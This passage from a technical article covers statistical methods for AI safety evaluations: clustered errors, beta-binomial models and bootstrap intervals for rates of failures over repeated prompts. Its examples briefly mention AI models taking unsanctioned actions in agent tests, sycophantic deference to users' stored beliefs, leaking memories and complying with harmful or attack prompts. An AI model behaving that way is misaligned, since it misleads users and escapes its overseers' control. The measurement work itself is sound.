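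For the fixed-set target, the 0.15% bound still holds however much the 200 prompts differ. For a given average failure rate, seeing no failures in 2,000 responses is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, so differences between prompts make that result less likely. A developer who reports no failures in 2,000 responses can claim a rate below 0.15% on the prompts tested, but only a rate below 1.5% on similar prompts.

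### How large the effect is in real evaluations

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic models. Questions are clustered by passage in DROP and RACE-H, which have several questions about each passage, and by problem in MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one.

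| Benchmark | Clustered standard error | Standard error for independent questions | Ratio | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 0.51% | 0.46% | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 1.62% | 0.86% | 1.88 | 3.5 |

Miller gives the numbers of questions and clusters only in a table whose other figures are invented. If those numbers match the data behind the ratios, DROP has about 16 questions per passage, RACE-H about three and MGSM ten per problem, and ρ is about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The estimate of ρ for DROP is probably too high if the number of questions varies widely between passages, because large clusters affect the variance disproportionately. Miller concludes that the published intervals for Meta's Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

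Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a larger effect. They tested whether four models could work out the best move against opponents who reason to different depths. Each model faced 160 combinations of game, opponent and type of information 20 times each, for about 3,200 trials. Zhang and Sarkar compared Wilson intervals for overall accuracy with intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole combinations instead of single trials. The bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide for the individual models and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled result of all four.

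A ratio of 4.1 means a design effect of about 17, so each model's 3,200 trials gave about as much information as 190 independent ones. With clusters of 20 trials the ratio can hardly exceed √20, or 4.5, so repetitions of the same combination must have had nearly the same result each time. All four models faced the same combinations, so pooled clusters have up to 80 trials, which raises the limit to √80, or 8.9. Cluster size explains the higher pooled ratio better than the number of combinations in the pooled sample, which is Zhang and Sarkar's explanation, because the design effect doesn't depend on the number of clusters.

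These figures don't transfer directly to safety tests, because the study measured correct play and Zhang and Sarkar chose the games and opponents to cover a range. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from its clearest record of past moves, they made the right move at least 80% of the time in one game and at most 2.5% in another. The bootstrap treats such differences as sampling variation, which is appropriate for a claim about games in general. For the average over these particular games, even the Wilson intervals are too wide.

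A model's temperature, which controls how random its responses are, also affects ρ. The four models in the study ran at a temperature of 0.2, where repeated responses are often similar. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature. The variance of p is then 1/12 and ρ is 1/3. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1 and ρ rises to 1. With ten responses per question, the design effect would increase from 4 to 10. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy.

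### Repeated sampling of safety prompts

Two studies sampled many responses to prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran all 5,694 prompts on two small open models, with five responses per prompt in the first run and 150 in the second.

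| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |

The failure rates hardly changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If every prompt had a failure probability of 7.5%, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in the first Qwen run and almost all 5,694 in the second. Of the 771 prompts that did fail in the first Qwen run, 764 failed again in the second.

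The counts in the table set a lower limit on ρ. In the first Qwen run, about 2,135 failures fell on 771 prompts. Spreading them as evenly as possible over those prompts gives the smallest variance consistent with the counts, which corresponds to a design effect of 2.7 and a ρ of 0.4. The same calculation for Gemma gives a ρ of about 0.3. The real failures were presumably spread less evenly, which would make the true values higher. A ρ of 0.56, as in the running example, is therefore plausible for a safety test of this kind. With 150 responses per prompt, even a ρ of 0.4 means a design effect of about 60.

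*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and more models. It took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories and sampled 100 responses to each prompt at temperature zero, giving 9,000 responses per model. Under a broad definition of failure that included incoherent text, Gemma 3n E4B failed 19.5% of the time. The 95% interval would extend 0.8 percentage points either side of this rate if all the responses were independent, and about 8 points if each prompt either always or never produced a failure. The correct width for the population target is between these, probably nearer the larger, because responses at temperature zero tend to repeat.

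Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial, but calls this a practical approximation and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be optimistic because of shared model state, temporary effects in the system that serves the model, and rate limits. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, assumes independence without this warning.

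Broadwater and Broadwater assume that responses to one prompt are independent once its failure probability is known. This is enough for the fixed-set variance and the design-effect formula. When the prompts themselves are a sample, however, responses aren't independent, because two responses to the same prompt share its failure probability. The serving effects in Broadwater's warning would violate even the weaker assumption that responses are independent given that probability. If a server fault spoiled 50 consecutive responses, the fixed-set interval would be too narrow as well. For a comparison of temperatures, Broadwater computed the error bars by resampling whole prompts, which allows for differences between prompts.

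Other evaluators have started to report both kinds of interval. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) is a marketing firm's audit of the brands that AI assistants recommend. The firm gives Wilson intervals for its main results but acknowledges that these are too narrow when results cluster within prompts. For a set of comparisons with 50 prompts and 750 runs per model, it treats the prompt as the unit of analysis and resamples whole prompts.

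### Clusters larger than a prompt

Prompts can also be related to one another. An evaluator may generate them from templates by changing names and details, write several versions of one scenario, or collect many requests on one topic. The 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts have 314 labels for intent and category, or about 18 prompts per label. Broadwater and Broadwater kept prompts with the same label together when they trained a model to predict failures. But their bootstrap intervals resample prompts individually, and they acknowledge that this ignores dependence between prompts with the same label.

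Suppose the 200 prompts in the running example came from 20 templates, ten from each. If the ten prompts with failures came from ten different templates, clustering by template would give a standard error of 0.65%, close to the 0.77% from clustering by prompt. If all ten came from the same template, only one template out of 20 would have failures. The standard error would then be 2.0%, as large as the estimated failure rate, and a normal interval would run from −1.9% to 5.9%. The individual counts are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who didn't record the templates could not tell which case applied.

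Evaluators should cluster by the largest group that a repetition of the experiment would draw as a unit. If a new test would use new templates, they should cluster by template, which also accounts for the repeated responses to each prompt. If the templates are fixed and only the names and details would change, clustering by prompt within each template is enough. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which would at least show readers how many independent units a result is based on.

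In tests of agents, shared environments can also connect runs. In AISI's tests, material left online and a faulty task prompt connected some of the runs. If the evaluator clusters by run, the calculation omits these connections. If the evaluator puts all the connected runs in one cluster, there may be only one observation left, which is not enough to estimate a variance. The evaluator would have to repeat the test in separate environments, with independently written tasks, to find out how much the result depends on the setup.

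## Statistical models for overdispersed counts

Statistical models for overdispersed counts describe how failures vary between prompts, whereas the clustered standard error measures only how much they vary. The models usually assume that each prompt's failure probability comes from a distribution. This lets an evaluator combine prompts with unequal numbers of responses, predict the results of a larger test and get a usable interval from fewer prompts. All three uses depend on the assumed distribution, and when failures are rare, the data contain little information about whether it is right.

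### The beta-binomial distribution

Suppose that the failure probability p of each prompt comes from a beta distribution, Beta(α, β). In the earlier Bayesian interval, a beta distribution expressed uncertainty about one failure rate. Here it describes real differences between prompts. Given p, the number of failures in m responses is binomial, and averaging over all values of p gives the *beta-binomial distribution*:

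P(X = x) = C(m, x) B(α + x, β + m − x) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the probabilities of a beta distribution add up to one. The average failure rate is p̄ = α/(α + β). The sum s = α + β is the *concentration*, which is large if the prompts are nearly alike and close to zero if each prompt almost always or almost never fails. The variance of p is p̄(1 − p̄)/(s + 1), so the intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(s + 1), and the variance of a prompt's count is

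m p̄(1 − p̄) × [1 + (m − 1)/(s + 1)].

This is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect.

The simplest way to fit the distribution is to match its mean and variance to the data. In the running example, the average rate is 0.02 and ρ is 0.556, so the concentration is 1/0.556 − 1 = 0.80. That gives α = 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 and β = 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. Both are below 1, so the curve peaks at both prompts that almost never fail and prompts that almost always fail.

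| Failures out of 10 responses | Prompts observed | Binomial prediction | Beta-binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 163.4 | 189.7 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 | 36.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 to 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The fit used only the mean and the variance, so its close match to the number of prompts with no failures is some evidence that the fitted distribution has the right shape. The binomial model predicts far too many prompts with one or two failures and almost none with more than five.

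An evaluator can also fit α and β by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed counts most probable. An interval for the average rate then contains every rate whose log-likelihood, with the concentration refitted at that rate, is within 1.92 (half of 1.96²) of the maximum. In the running example, this interval is 0.9% to 4.1%, nearly the same as the 0.96% to 4.1% given by the simpler Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 333.

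With failures on only ten prompts, the same method gives a 95% interval for ρ of about 0.36 to 0.79, so the design effect could be anywhere from 4 to 8.

### The negative binomial and quasi-likelihood

The corresponding model for events without a fixed number of trials is the negative binomial. Each run's event rate follows a *gamma distribution*, a distribution for positive numbers, with mean μ and variance μ²/k, and the run's count is Poisson with that rate. The variance of the counts is μ + μ²/k, the same formula used for the transform. The first term is the average Poisson variance, and the second is the variance in rates between runs. The probability that a run has no events is (1 + μ/k)⁻ᵏ.

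This formula helps with AISI's Mythos 5 runs, which produced 17 unsanctioned actions across nine of 43 runs. The number in each run isn't public. A k of about 0.24 reproduces both the average of 0.395 actions per run and the 34 runs with none. The variance is then 2.6 times the Poisson value. The standard error is 1.6 times the Poisson value, within the range of 1.3 to 2.2 allowed by the possible splits of the 17 actions among the nine runs. Applying this correction on the square-root scale gives an interval of 15 to 76 actions per 100 runs, compared with Garwood's 23 to 63. The actual counts for each run would be better, since this interval relies on an assumed gamma distribution in their place.

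The negative binomial suits yes-or-no trials less well. Fitted to the running example, it gives expected counts of 186 prompts with no failures and 0.4 prompts with more than ten failures, which is impossible because each prompt has only ten responses.

*Quasi-likelihood* specifies only the variance, not the distribution. The evaluator assumes that the variance is φ times the binomial or Poisson value, estimates φ from the data, and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √φ. In the running example, φ is the dispersion statistic, 6.0, and the interval is the same as the clustered one. Because the method assumes no distribution, it can't be wrong about the distribution's shape, but it also can't predict how many prompts will have no failures. It applies the same φ to every prompt, although at a ρ of 0.56 the design effect is 6 for prompts with ten responses and 56 for prompts with 100. It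 is therefore best suited to tests with equal numbers of responses per prompt.

### Random prompt effects and partial pooling

Evaluators often want to know how failure rates depend on the language model, the type of request or the language of the prompt, and also to allow for differences between individual prompts. A *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) can do both. Its simplest logistic form is

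log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The term uᵢ is a *random effect*, the amount by which prompt i raises or lowers the log-odds of failure. The evaluator estimates σ, the spread of these effects, and treats the tested prompts as a sample from the same distribution. Terms for language model or request type are added to μ. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same structure in weapons testing, where random effects account for differences between test days so that the results can apply beyond the few days tested.

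Random effects lead to *partial pooling*, in which the estimate for each prompt combines its own result with the results of the others. The arithmetic is easiest in the beta-binomial model, where the estimate for a prompt with x failures in m responses is

(α + x)/(s + m).

In the running example, this puts a weight of 93% on the prompt's own failure rate and 7% on the average. A prompt that failed ten times out of ten gets an estimate of 92.7%, one that failed once gets 9.4%, and one that never failed gets 0.15%. If the prompts had differed much less, with a concentration of 40, the weight on the average would be 80% and the estimate for a prompt with one failure would be 3.6%. The evaluator estimates the concentration from all the prompts, so the data determine how much the estimates are pooled.

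A logistic mixed model also makes it easy to report the wrong failure rate, because converting its intercept μ to a probability gives the rate for a typical prompt, one with uᵢ = 0, and not the average over prompts. With μ = −10.9 and σ = 5, the average failure rate is 2.0% and ρ is 0.54, close to the running example, but the typical prompt fails only about once in 54,000 tries. The average is about 1,100 times higher because the random effects are symmetric in log-odds but not in probability. A prompt 2.5 standard deviations above the centre fails 83% of the time, while one equally far below barely lowers the average because the typical rate is already close to zero. To get the average rate, the evaluator has to simulate many values of uᵢ, convert each μ + uᵢ to a probability and average the results.

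### Coverage and precision in tests

Bowyer and colleagues simulated both independent questions and clustered ones, such as several questions about one passage. They drew each cluster's success rate from a beta distribution. The mean of that distribution was the language model's overall success rate, drawn from a uniform distribution, and its concentration was drawn from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1. Their Bayesian method draws many pairs of overall success rate and concentration from the same priors and weights each pair by the beta-binomial probability of the observed counts. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted success rates.

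This was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals that ignored the clusters, including Wilson's, fell short, as did normal intervals with clustered standard errors. The largest data sets had only 100 questions, so the clustered standard errors were estimated from few clusters. The clustering was also strong, since the priors imply an average ρ of about 0.6.

As in the simulation with independent questions, the data came from exactly the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. When the data did not match the priors, the method's coverage again generally stayed at or above that of normal intervals. Bowyer and colleagues know of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data, but the likelihood interval for the running example is frequentist and uses the same beta-binomial model. The comparison did not include that interval, so although the simulation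 is good evidence for modelling the clusters, it doesn't show that the priors are necessary.

NIST compared GLMMs with *regression-free* methods, which average the scores directly, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the population target, the estimates were similar and the GLMM intervals were the narrowest. Keller and colleagues report that the GLMMs also produced correct estimates in simulations, where the true values are known. NIST adds that the GLMM must be well specified. Its narrower interval comes partly from assumptions about the questions, and if these are wrong, the interval's coverage may be too low.

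NIST also used these statistical models to separate variation between questions from variation between repeated responses to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, results were consistent when a question was repeated but differed widely between questions. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, results differed less between questions but were less consistent when a question was repeated. Repeated responses therefore add less information about the population of questions in the penguin task.

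### Better fit and what it means for the interval

Several recent studies compare beta-binomial and binomial models by how well they predict data. A common measure is the *expected log predictive density* (ELPD), the sum of the log-probabilities that a fitted model gives to observations left out of the fit. A higher ELPD indicates better prediction, and a difference of 100 is very large.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive language models could rediscover 95 known security vulnerabilities. Each model made four passes over every vulnerability with a generated briefing about the code and four without, for 7,600 passes in all. The statistical models gave each scanner a strength and each vulnerability a difficulty. The beta-binomial version had an ELPD 155 higher than the binomial version, with a standard error of 21. The advantage was 105 when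 the models also let vulnerabilities differ in how well they separate strong scanners from weak ones. AISLE, which built the benchmark, sells vulnerability detection and found the original vulnerabilities, but this is less of a concern for a comparison of statistical models than for claims about scanners.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) applied *HiBayES*, a framework from AISI for hierarchical Bayesian models, to results from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four language models, some run at several levels of reasoning effort, made about ten attempts per task, for a total of 11,650 observations. On most tasks, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. The beta-binomial model predicted the data better than the binomial model according to WAIC, an estimate of predictive accuracy, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations of agents.

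The binomial models in both studies already allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks. The beta-binomial adds variation for each combination of task and system. Its advantage therefore suggests that a particular system consistently succeeds or fails at a particular task beyond what its overall strength and the task's difficulty explain. A small concentration means that passes agree more than independent ones would. Simecek and colleagues found this in their comparison, but they describe a small concentration as meaning that passes agree less.

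In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek applied a beta-binomial model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The model fitted both markedly better than a binomial model. The rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The beta-binomial model may therefore be much more useful for judging whether two systems with adjacent ranks differ than for ranking them.

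When tasks differ, the interval should be wider than the binomial one if the target is new tasks, but narrower if it is the same tasks. A better-fitting model therefore doesn't always call for a wider interval. Expected log predictive density (ELPD) measures how well a model predicts counts, so evaluators can't use it to choose between these targets.

HiBayES also overstates the difference between hierarchical and conventional intervals in one comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The hierarchical model's 95% credible intervals are 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues point out that the standard errors are much narrower, but they are comparing bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. Conventional 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, practically the same as the credible intervals.

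### Few responses, few groups and few failures

When each prompt has its own prior, the priors can dominate the result even in a large test. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests and gave each request's refusal probability an independent Beta(½, ½) prior. The model refused 98 requests when it always chose its most probable next word. With 50 sampled responses per request, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94, so sampling revealed about four unreliable refusals that a single deterministic response would have missed.

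The same analysis was much less certain with only ten responses per request. A request refused ten times out of ten has a 69% posterior probability of a refusal rate above 95%, compared with 98% for a request refused 50 times out of 50. A hierarchical model would have needed fewer responses, because it could also use the data from the other requests, which show that the AI model refuses nearly everything.

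Independent priors can give a seriously misleading estimate of the average failure rate. In the running example, they would produce an average of 6.4%, with a 95% credible interval of 5.5% to 7.3%, although the observed rate is 2%. Each prior adds half a failure to its prompt, so the 200 priors add 100 failures to the 40 that occurred, though Longjohn and colleagues did not use independent priors to average refusals. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, included a baseline with independent uniform priors and 25 responses per prompt. On a test of whether models invent JavaScript packages, the baseline estimated a rate of 7% when the observed rate was 4%.

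A hierarchical model avoids this error by estimating the distribution of rates from the data. But it still needs a prior for how much the groups differ, and data from only a few groups can't correct a poor prior. In the HiBayES analysis of coding and reasoning, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the two domains differ by 1.8. The prior hardly affects the estimates for these domains, because each has thousands of questions. But an interval for performance across domains in general depends heavily on the prior, because two domains provide almost no information about how much others would vary.

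Zero failures leave the concentration completely undetermined. For 200 prompts with ten clean responses each, and a uniform prior on the average failure rate, the 95% upper bound depends on the concentration as follows:

| Concentration | ρ | Upper bound on the average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.57% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.21% |

The middle row uses the running example's ρ, for which the effective sample size gave a rougher bound of 0.9%. The beta-binomial bound is lower because some of the prompts that fail would do so only occasionally, so it would take more of them to produce the same average. If the evaluator uses the gamma prior of Bowyer and colleagues for the concentration instead of fixing it, the bound is about 0.9%. The evaluator can't tell from the data which of these figures is right, and the only bound that needs no assumption about ρ is still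 1.5%.

Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that a Bayesian analysis states its assumptions openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend *prior predictive checks*, in which the evaluator simulates data from the prior to see whether the data look plausible. Such a check can catch an absurd prior, but with zero failures many plausible priors remain. Reporting the bound for a low, a middle and a high concentration would show how much it depends on that choice.

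### Prompts with small but unknown failure rates

The beta and logistic-normal distributions can have almost the same mean and variance but imply different failure rates for prompts that have not failed yet. In the running example, the fitted beta distribution implies that half of all prompts fail less than once in a billion billion tries. In the logistic model with σ = 5, the typical prompt fails once in 54,000 tries. With ten responses per prompt, the beta-binomial predicts 189.7 prompts without failures and the logistic model predicts 188.2, so we can't use the observed 190 to choose between them. With 100 responses per prompt, the beta-binomial predicts at least one failure on about 17 of the 200 prompts, and the logistic model on about 27.

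We can use the repeated AIR-Bench runs by Broadwater and Broadwater to test a beta-binomial's predictions on real safety prompts. We can fit the model to the average failure rate and the number of prompts that failed in five responses, then predict how many would fail at least once in 150 responses.

| | Prompts failing in 5 responses | Predicted for 150 | Observed for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 771 | about 1,460 | 1,554 |
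| Gemma 3n E4B | 84 | about 210 | 290 |

The prediction is only 6% too low for Qwen, but it misses more than a quarter of the prompts for Gemma, whose failures are rarer. The beta distribution gave too little weight to prompts with low failure rates. This would matter to a developer who wants to find every prompt that can fail, but it matters much less for the average failure rate, because prompts that rarely fail contribute little to it.

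The estimated average can still be wrong, because neither distribution can reveal a rare kind of prompt that always fails and that the sample missed. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, such as looking at the estimated difficulty of each question. These checks can find a poor fit among the tested prompts, but they work less well for types of prompt not in the sample.

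### Clusters inferred from the text

All of these models require trials to be grouped into clusters. Responses to the same prompt form an obvious cluster, but related prompts often have no labels. Llewellyn and colleagues infer the clusters from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. Their model treats the number of clusters as unknown, with a prior centred on about half the number of prompts. For each possible number, a standard algorithm clusters the most similar prompts, and the model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate.

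The method was tested on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, with 25 responses per prompt. On prompts left out of the fit, it reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% and raised the expected log predictive density (ELPD) by 20 to 450 compared with models that ignored the clusters. Similar wording therefore predicted similar failures in these sets. The gain may be smaller where prompts are less repetitive, and a small change in wording can sometimes turn a refusal into compliance.

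Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Many of their intervals are narrower than the naive ones, although having fewer independent prompts would normally widen them. For one attack on the Mamba-2.8B model, the naive interval for the success rate is 22% to 40%, and theirs is 24% to 28%. Their intervals are narrower because they average over the fixed set of clusters in the test and don't allow for new clusters. A developer who wants to know about new attacks of the same kind would still need a wider interval.

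The method also changes the quantity it estimates, because it gives every cluster equal weight, regardless of how many prompts the cluster contains. In the same test, the observed rate was 31%, the embedding model gave 26%, and a model with clusters labelled by people gave 20%, which is outside the embedding model's interval. Equal weights are reasonable if the number of prompts per cluster is an accident of how someone wrote the benchmark, but not if it reflects how often users make each request. Llewellyn and colleagues found that a second measure of text similarity gave broadly similar results. An evaluator who has to infer clusters could make the same check, and could also keep the original target's weights and use the clusters only to calculate the uncertainty.

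## Bootstrap intervals

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, so it needs neither a formula for the standard error nor an assumed distribution of failure rates. An evaluator who could repeat a test thousands of times would see directly how much the failure rate varies. The bootstrap imitates those repetitions with the results the evaluator already has:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so that some results appear several times and others not at all.
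2. Compute the failure rate in this *resample*.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled rates as the ends of the interval.

This is the *percentile interval* from the most basic version of the method, which Berrar calls the ordinary non-parametric bootstrap. The draws have to be with replacement, because a full-sized draw without replacement would only shuffle the data and always give the same rate.

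Resampling takes little compute because it needs no further responses from the model. With 1,000 resamples, only about 25 rates lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the ends move a little when the evaluator reruns the calculation with different random numbers. The ends move less with 10,000 resamples, but the extra resamples add no information to the original data.

### The unit of resampling

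The first step does not define what counts as one result. In the running example, the evaluator could resample single responses, responses within each prompt, or whole prompts.

| What the evaluator resamples | Standard error | 95% percentile interval | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 2,000 responses | 0.31% | 1.4% to 2.7% | Neither |
| Ten responses within each prompt | 0.20% | 1.6% to 2.4% | Fixed set |
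| Whole prompts, each with its ten responses | 0.76% | 0.7% to 3.7% | Population |

Bootstrapping single responses does not account for clustering by prompt. It draws the ten failures on the worst prompt separately, as if they were independent, so the interval is close to the binomial one. Miller warns that related questions violate the independence assumption of the bootstrap as well as that of the central limit theorem.

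Resampling within prompts keeps all 200 prompts in every resample and redraws only their responses. The prompt that failed ten times out of ten contributes ten failures every time, as it presumably would in a real rerun. With m responses per prompt, this method captures only (m − 1)/m of the variance within prompts, so the interval is about 5% too narrow with ten responses and about 30% too narrow with two. With one response per prompt, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. When m is at least two, multiplying the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval by √(m/(m − 1)) removes most of the error.

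Resampling whole prompts is called the *cluster bootstrap*. Its standard error matches the clustered standard error, and its interval extends further above the estimate than below, because a resample can include the worst prompts two or three times but can at most leave them out. If a new test would use new templates, the evaluator should resample whole templates, as Zhang and Sarkar resampled whole combinations of game, opponent and information.

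### PersistBench's prompt-level bootstrap

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 language models misuse stored memories about a user. One set of 200 prompts tests whether a memory leaks into an unrelated request. Another 200 test for sycophancy, here meaning that the model defers to the user's stored beliefs when it should answer objectively. Each model answered each of these prompts three times, and a prompt counted as failed if at least one response was a failure. The main results table gives 95% bootstrap intervals without specifying the resampling unit, which is given in an appendix. Pulipaka and colleagues resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, keeping all the responses to a prompt together, and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

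The prompt is the right unit to resample for the population target. But the scoring rule already reduces each prompt to a single yes-or-no result, so the number of failed prompts in a resample follows a binomial distribution. A Wilson interval would address the same target and handle low counts better. GPT-5.2 failed on eight of the 200 leakage prompts (4%). The bootstrap interval is 1.5% to 7.0%, and the Wilson interval is 2.0% to 7.7%. Keeping each prompt's responses together would have affected the width if the benchmark had averaged over all 600 responses.

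The scoring rule also affects the failure rate. GPT-5.2's failure rate on the sycophancy prompts was 36% with one response per prompt and 59% with three. The interval for the three-response rate, 52% to 66%, doesn't apply to a user who asks once.

Pulipaka and colleagues justify the bootstrap by assuming that their prompts are independent draws from a broader domain. The prompts came from an automated search that favoured memories and requests likely to make models fail. For the leakage set, they cut 875 candidates to 251 by checking them on models not used in the search and removing near-duplicates. The interval therefore applies to prompts that such a search would produce, which may be very different from the requests that users send.

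### A simulation of four cluster methods

In July 2026 the engineering blog of the job site Indeed published a simulation of several ways to bootstrap repeated responses. The simulated model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time. Its accuracy depended only on an input's true category and ranged from 62% to 77%, so the intraclass correlation ρ was small, about 0.025. The simulation ran 2,000 evaluations per setting, with 5,000 resamples each. The target was the accuracy of a single response. The table gives the results for 200 inputs with five responses each.

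| Method | What each resampled input contributes | Coverage | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | All five responses | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical | Five responses redrawn from its own five | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Single-draw | One response picked at random | 100% | 12.7 |
| Majority vote | The most common of its five answers | 0% | 8.9 |

The cluster bootstrap's coverage is within simulation error of 95%, where the coverage estimate comes from 2,000 evaluations and has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The bootstrap accounts for the randomness of the responses even though it never redraws them, because each input's five results differ from its long-run average by chance, and these differences add to the spread between inputs.

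The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the responses, so it counts most of this randomness twice. Its intervals were 1.3 times as wide as the cluster bootstrap's. They extended about 2.6 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which explains the 99% coverage.

The single-draw bootstrap takes an estimate from 1,000 responses and gives it an interval meant for an estimate from 200. The interval extended about four standard errors on either side, so it practically always contained the true accuracy. Using more responses gives a more precise measure of the same target, the accuracy of one response. This is true even when a deployed system will answer each request only once, which is why analysts might choose the single-draw bootstrap.

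The majority-vote version fails because it measures the accuracy of a different system. For example, if there are two possible answers and a model is right 70% of the time on every input, the majority of three responses is right 78% of the time. In the simulation with five responses, the width of the intervals implies a majority-vote accuracy of about 88%, far above the true 70%. With two responses and random tie-breaking, voting is equivalent to picking one response, and coverage was 95.3%. With three responses, coverage fell to 6.7%. Voting would be correct for a product that takes a vote before it answers.

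In the running example, a vote over ten responses would count two prompts as failed and decide two more by a coin toss. The estimated failure rate would average 1.5% instead of 2%, because the vote discards failures on prompts that usually pass.

A higher ρ makes the intervals from the first three methods more similar in width. At the running example's ρ of 0.56, the hierarchical interval would be about 3% wider than the cluster interval, and the single-draw interval about 30% wider. ρ has also been estimated for real data, using the difference between answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on mathematics and biology questions. The estimates for five models ranged from about 0 to 0.89, so the simulation's 0.025 is near the low end.

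The simulation provides little evidence about rare failures. With 30% of answers wrong, a typical simulated evaluation had about 300 failures across roughly 160 of the 200 inputs, whereas the running example has 40 failures on ten prompts.

### Few failures and few clusters

If a test has no failures, every bootstrap resample has none either, and the percentile interval runs from 0% to 0%. The interval also has zero width when every trial fails. Three models in PersistBench failed on all 200 sycophancy prompts, and Pulipaka and colleagues report the models' intervals as 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for that result is 98.1% to 100%. For zero failures, the evaluator needs one of the binomial bounds.

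With only a few failures, the percentile interval has some width but is too narrow. For one failure in 50 independent trials, a resample usually contains between zero and three failures, so the interval is 0% to 6%. That is almost the Wald interval with its negative part cut off, whereas Wilson's interval extends to 10.5%. The resemblance to the Wald interval explains why the percentile intervals of Bowyer and colleagues, with 10,000 resamples each, fell short of nominal coverage in small data sets, just as normal intervals did. On a real mathematics competition with 15 problems, some of the bootstrap intervals had zero width.

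Clustering makes the shortage of failures worse. In the running example, the prompt with ten failures is missing from about 37% of resamples, since the chance that 200 draws all miss it is (199/200)²⁰⁰. The average failure rate in those resamples is 1.5%. In another 26% of resamples, the prompt appears at least twice. The resamples imitate new samples reasonably well if one prompt in 200 is of this kind. But the evaluator has seen only one such prompt, and the true share could easily be one in 100 or one in 1,000.

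The first sample can also miss all such prompts, and then no resample will contain one. In the earlier example of a sample without the two worst prompts, the cluster bootstrap interval ends at almost exactly 2%, so it barely reaches the true rate.

With few clusters, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow even when failures are common. A 2007 study by Field and Welsh, which had far fewer clusters than the simulation, found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance. One reason is that the bootstrap divides by g instead of g − 1 when measuring the spread between g clusters. Unlike a t interval, the percentile interval also makes no allowance for error in the estimated variance. With 20 clusters and roughly symmetric data, the two effects together make the percentile interval about 9% narrower than a t interval.

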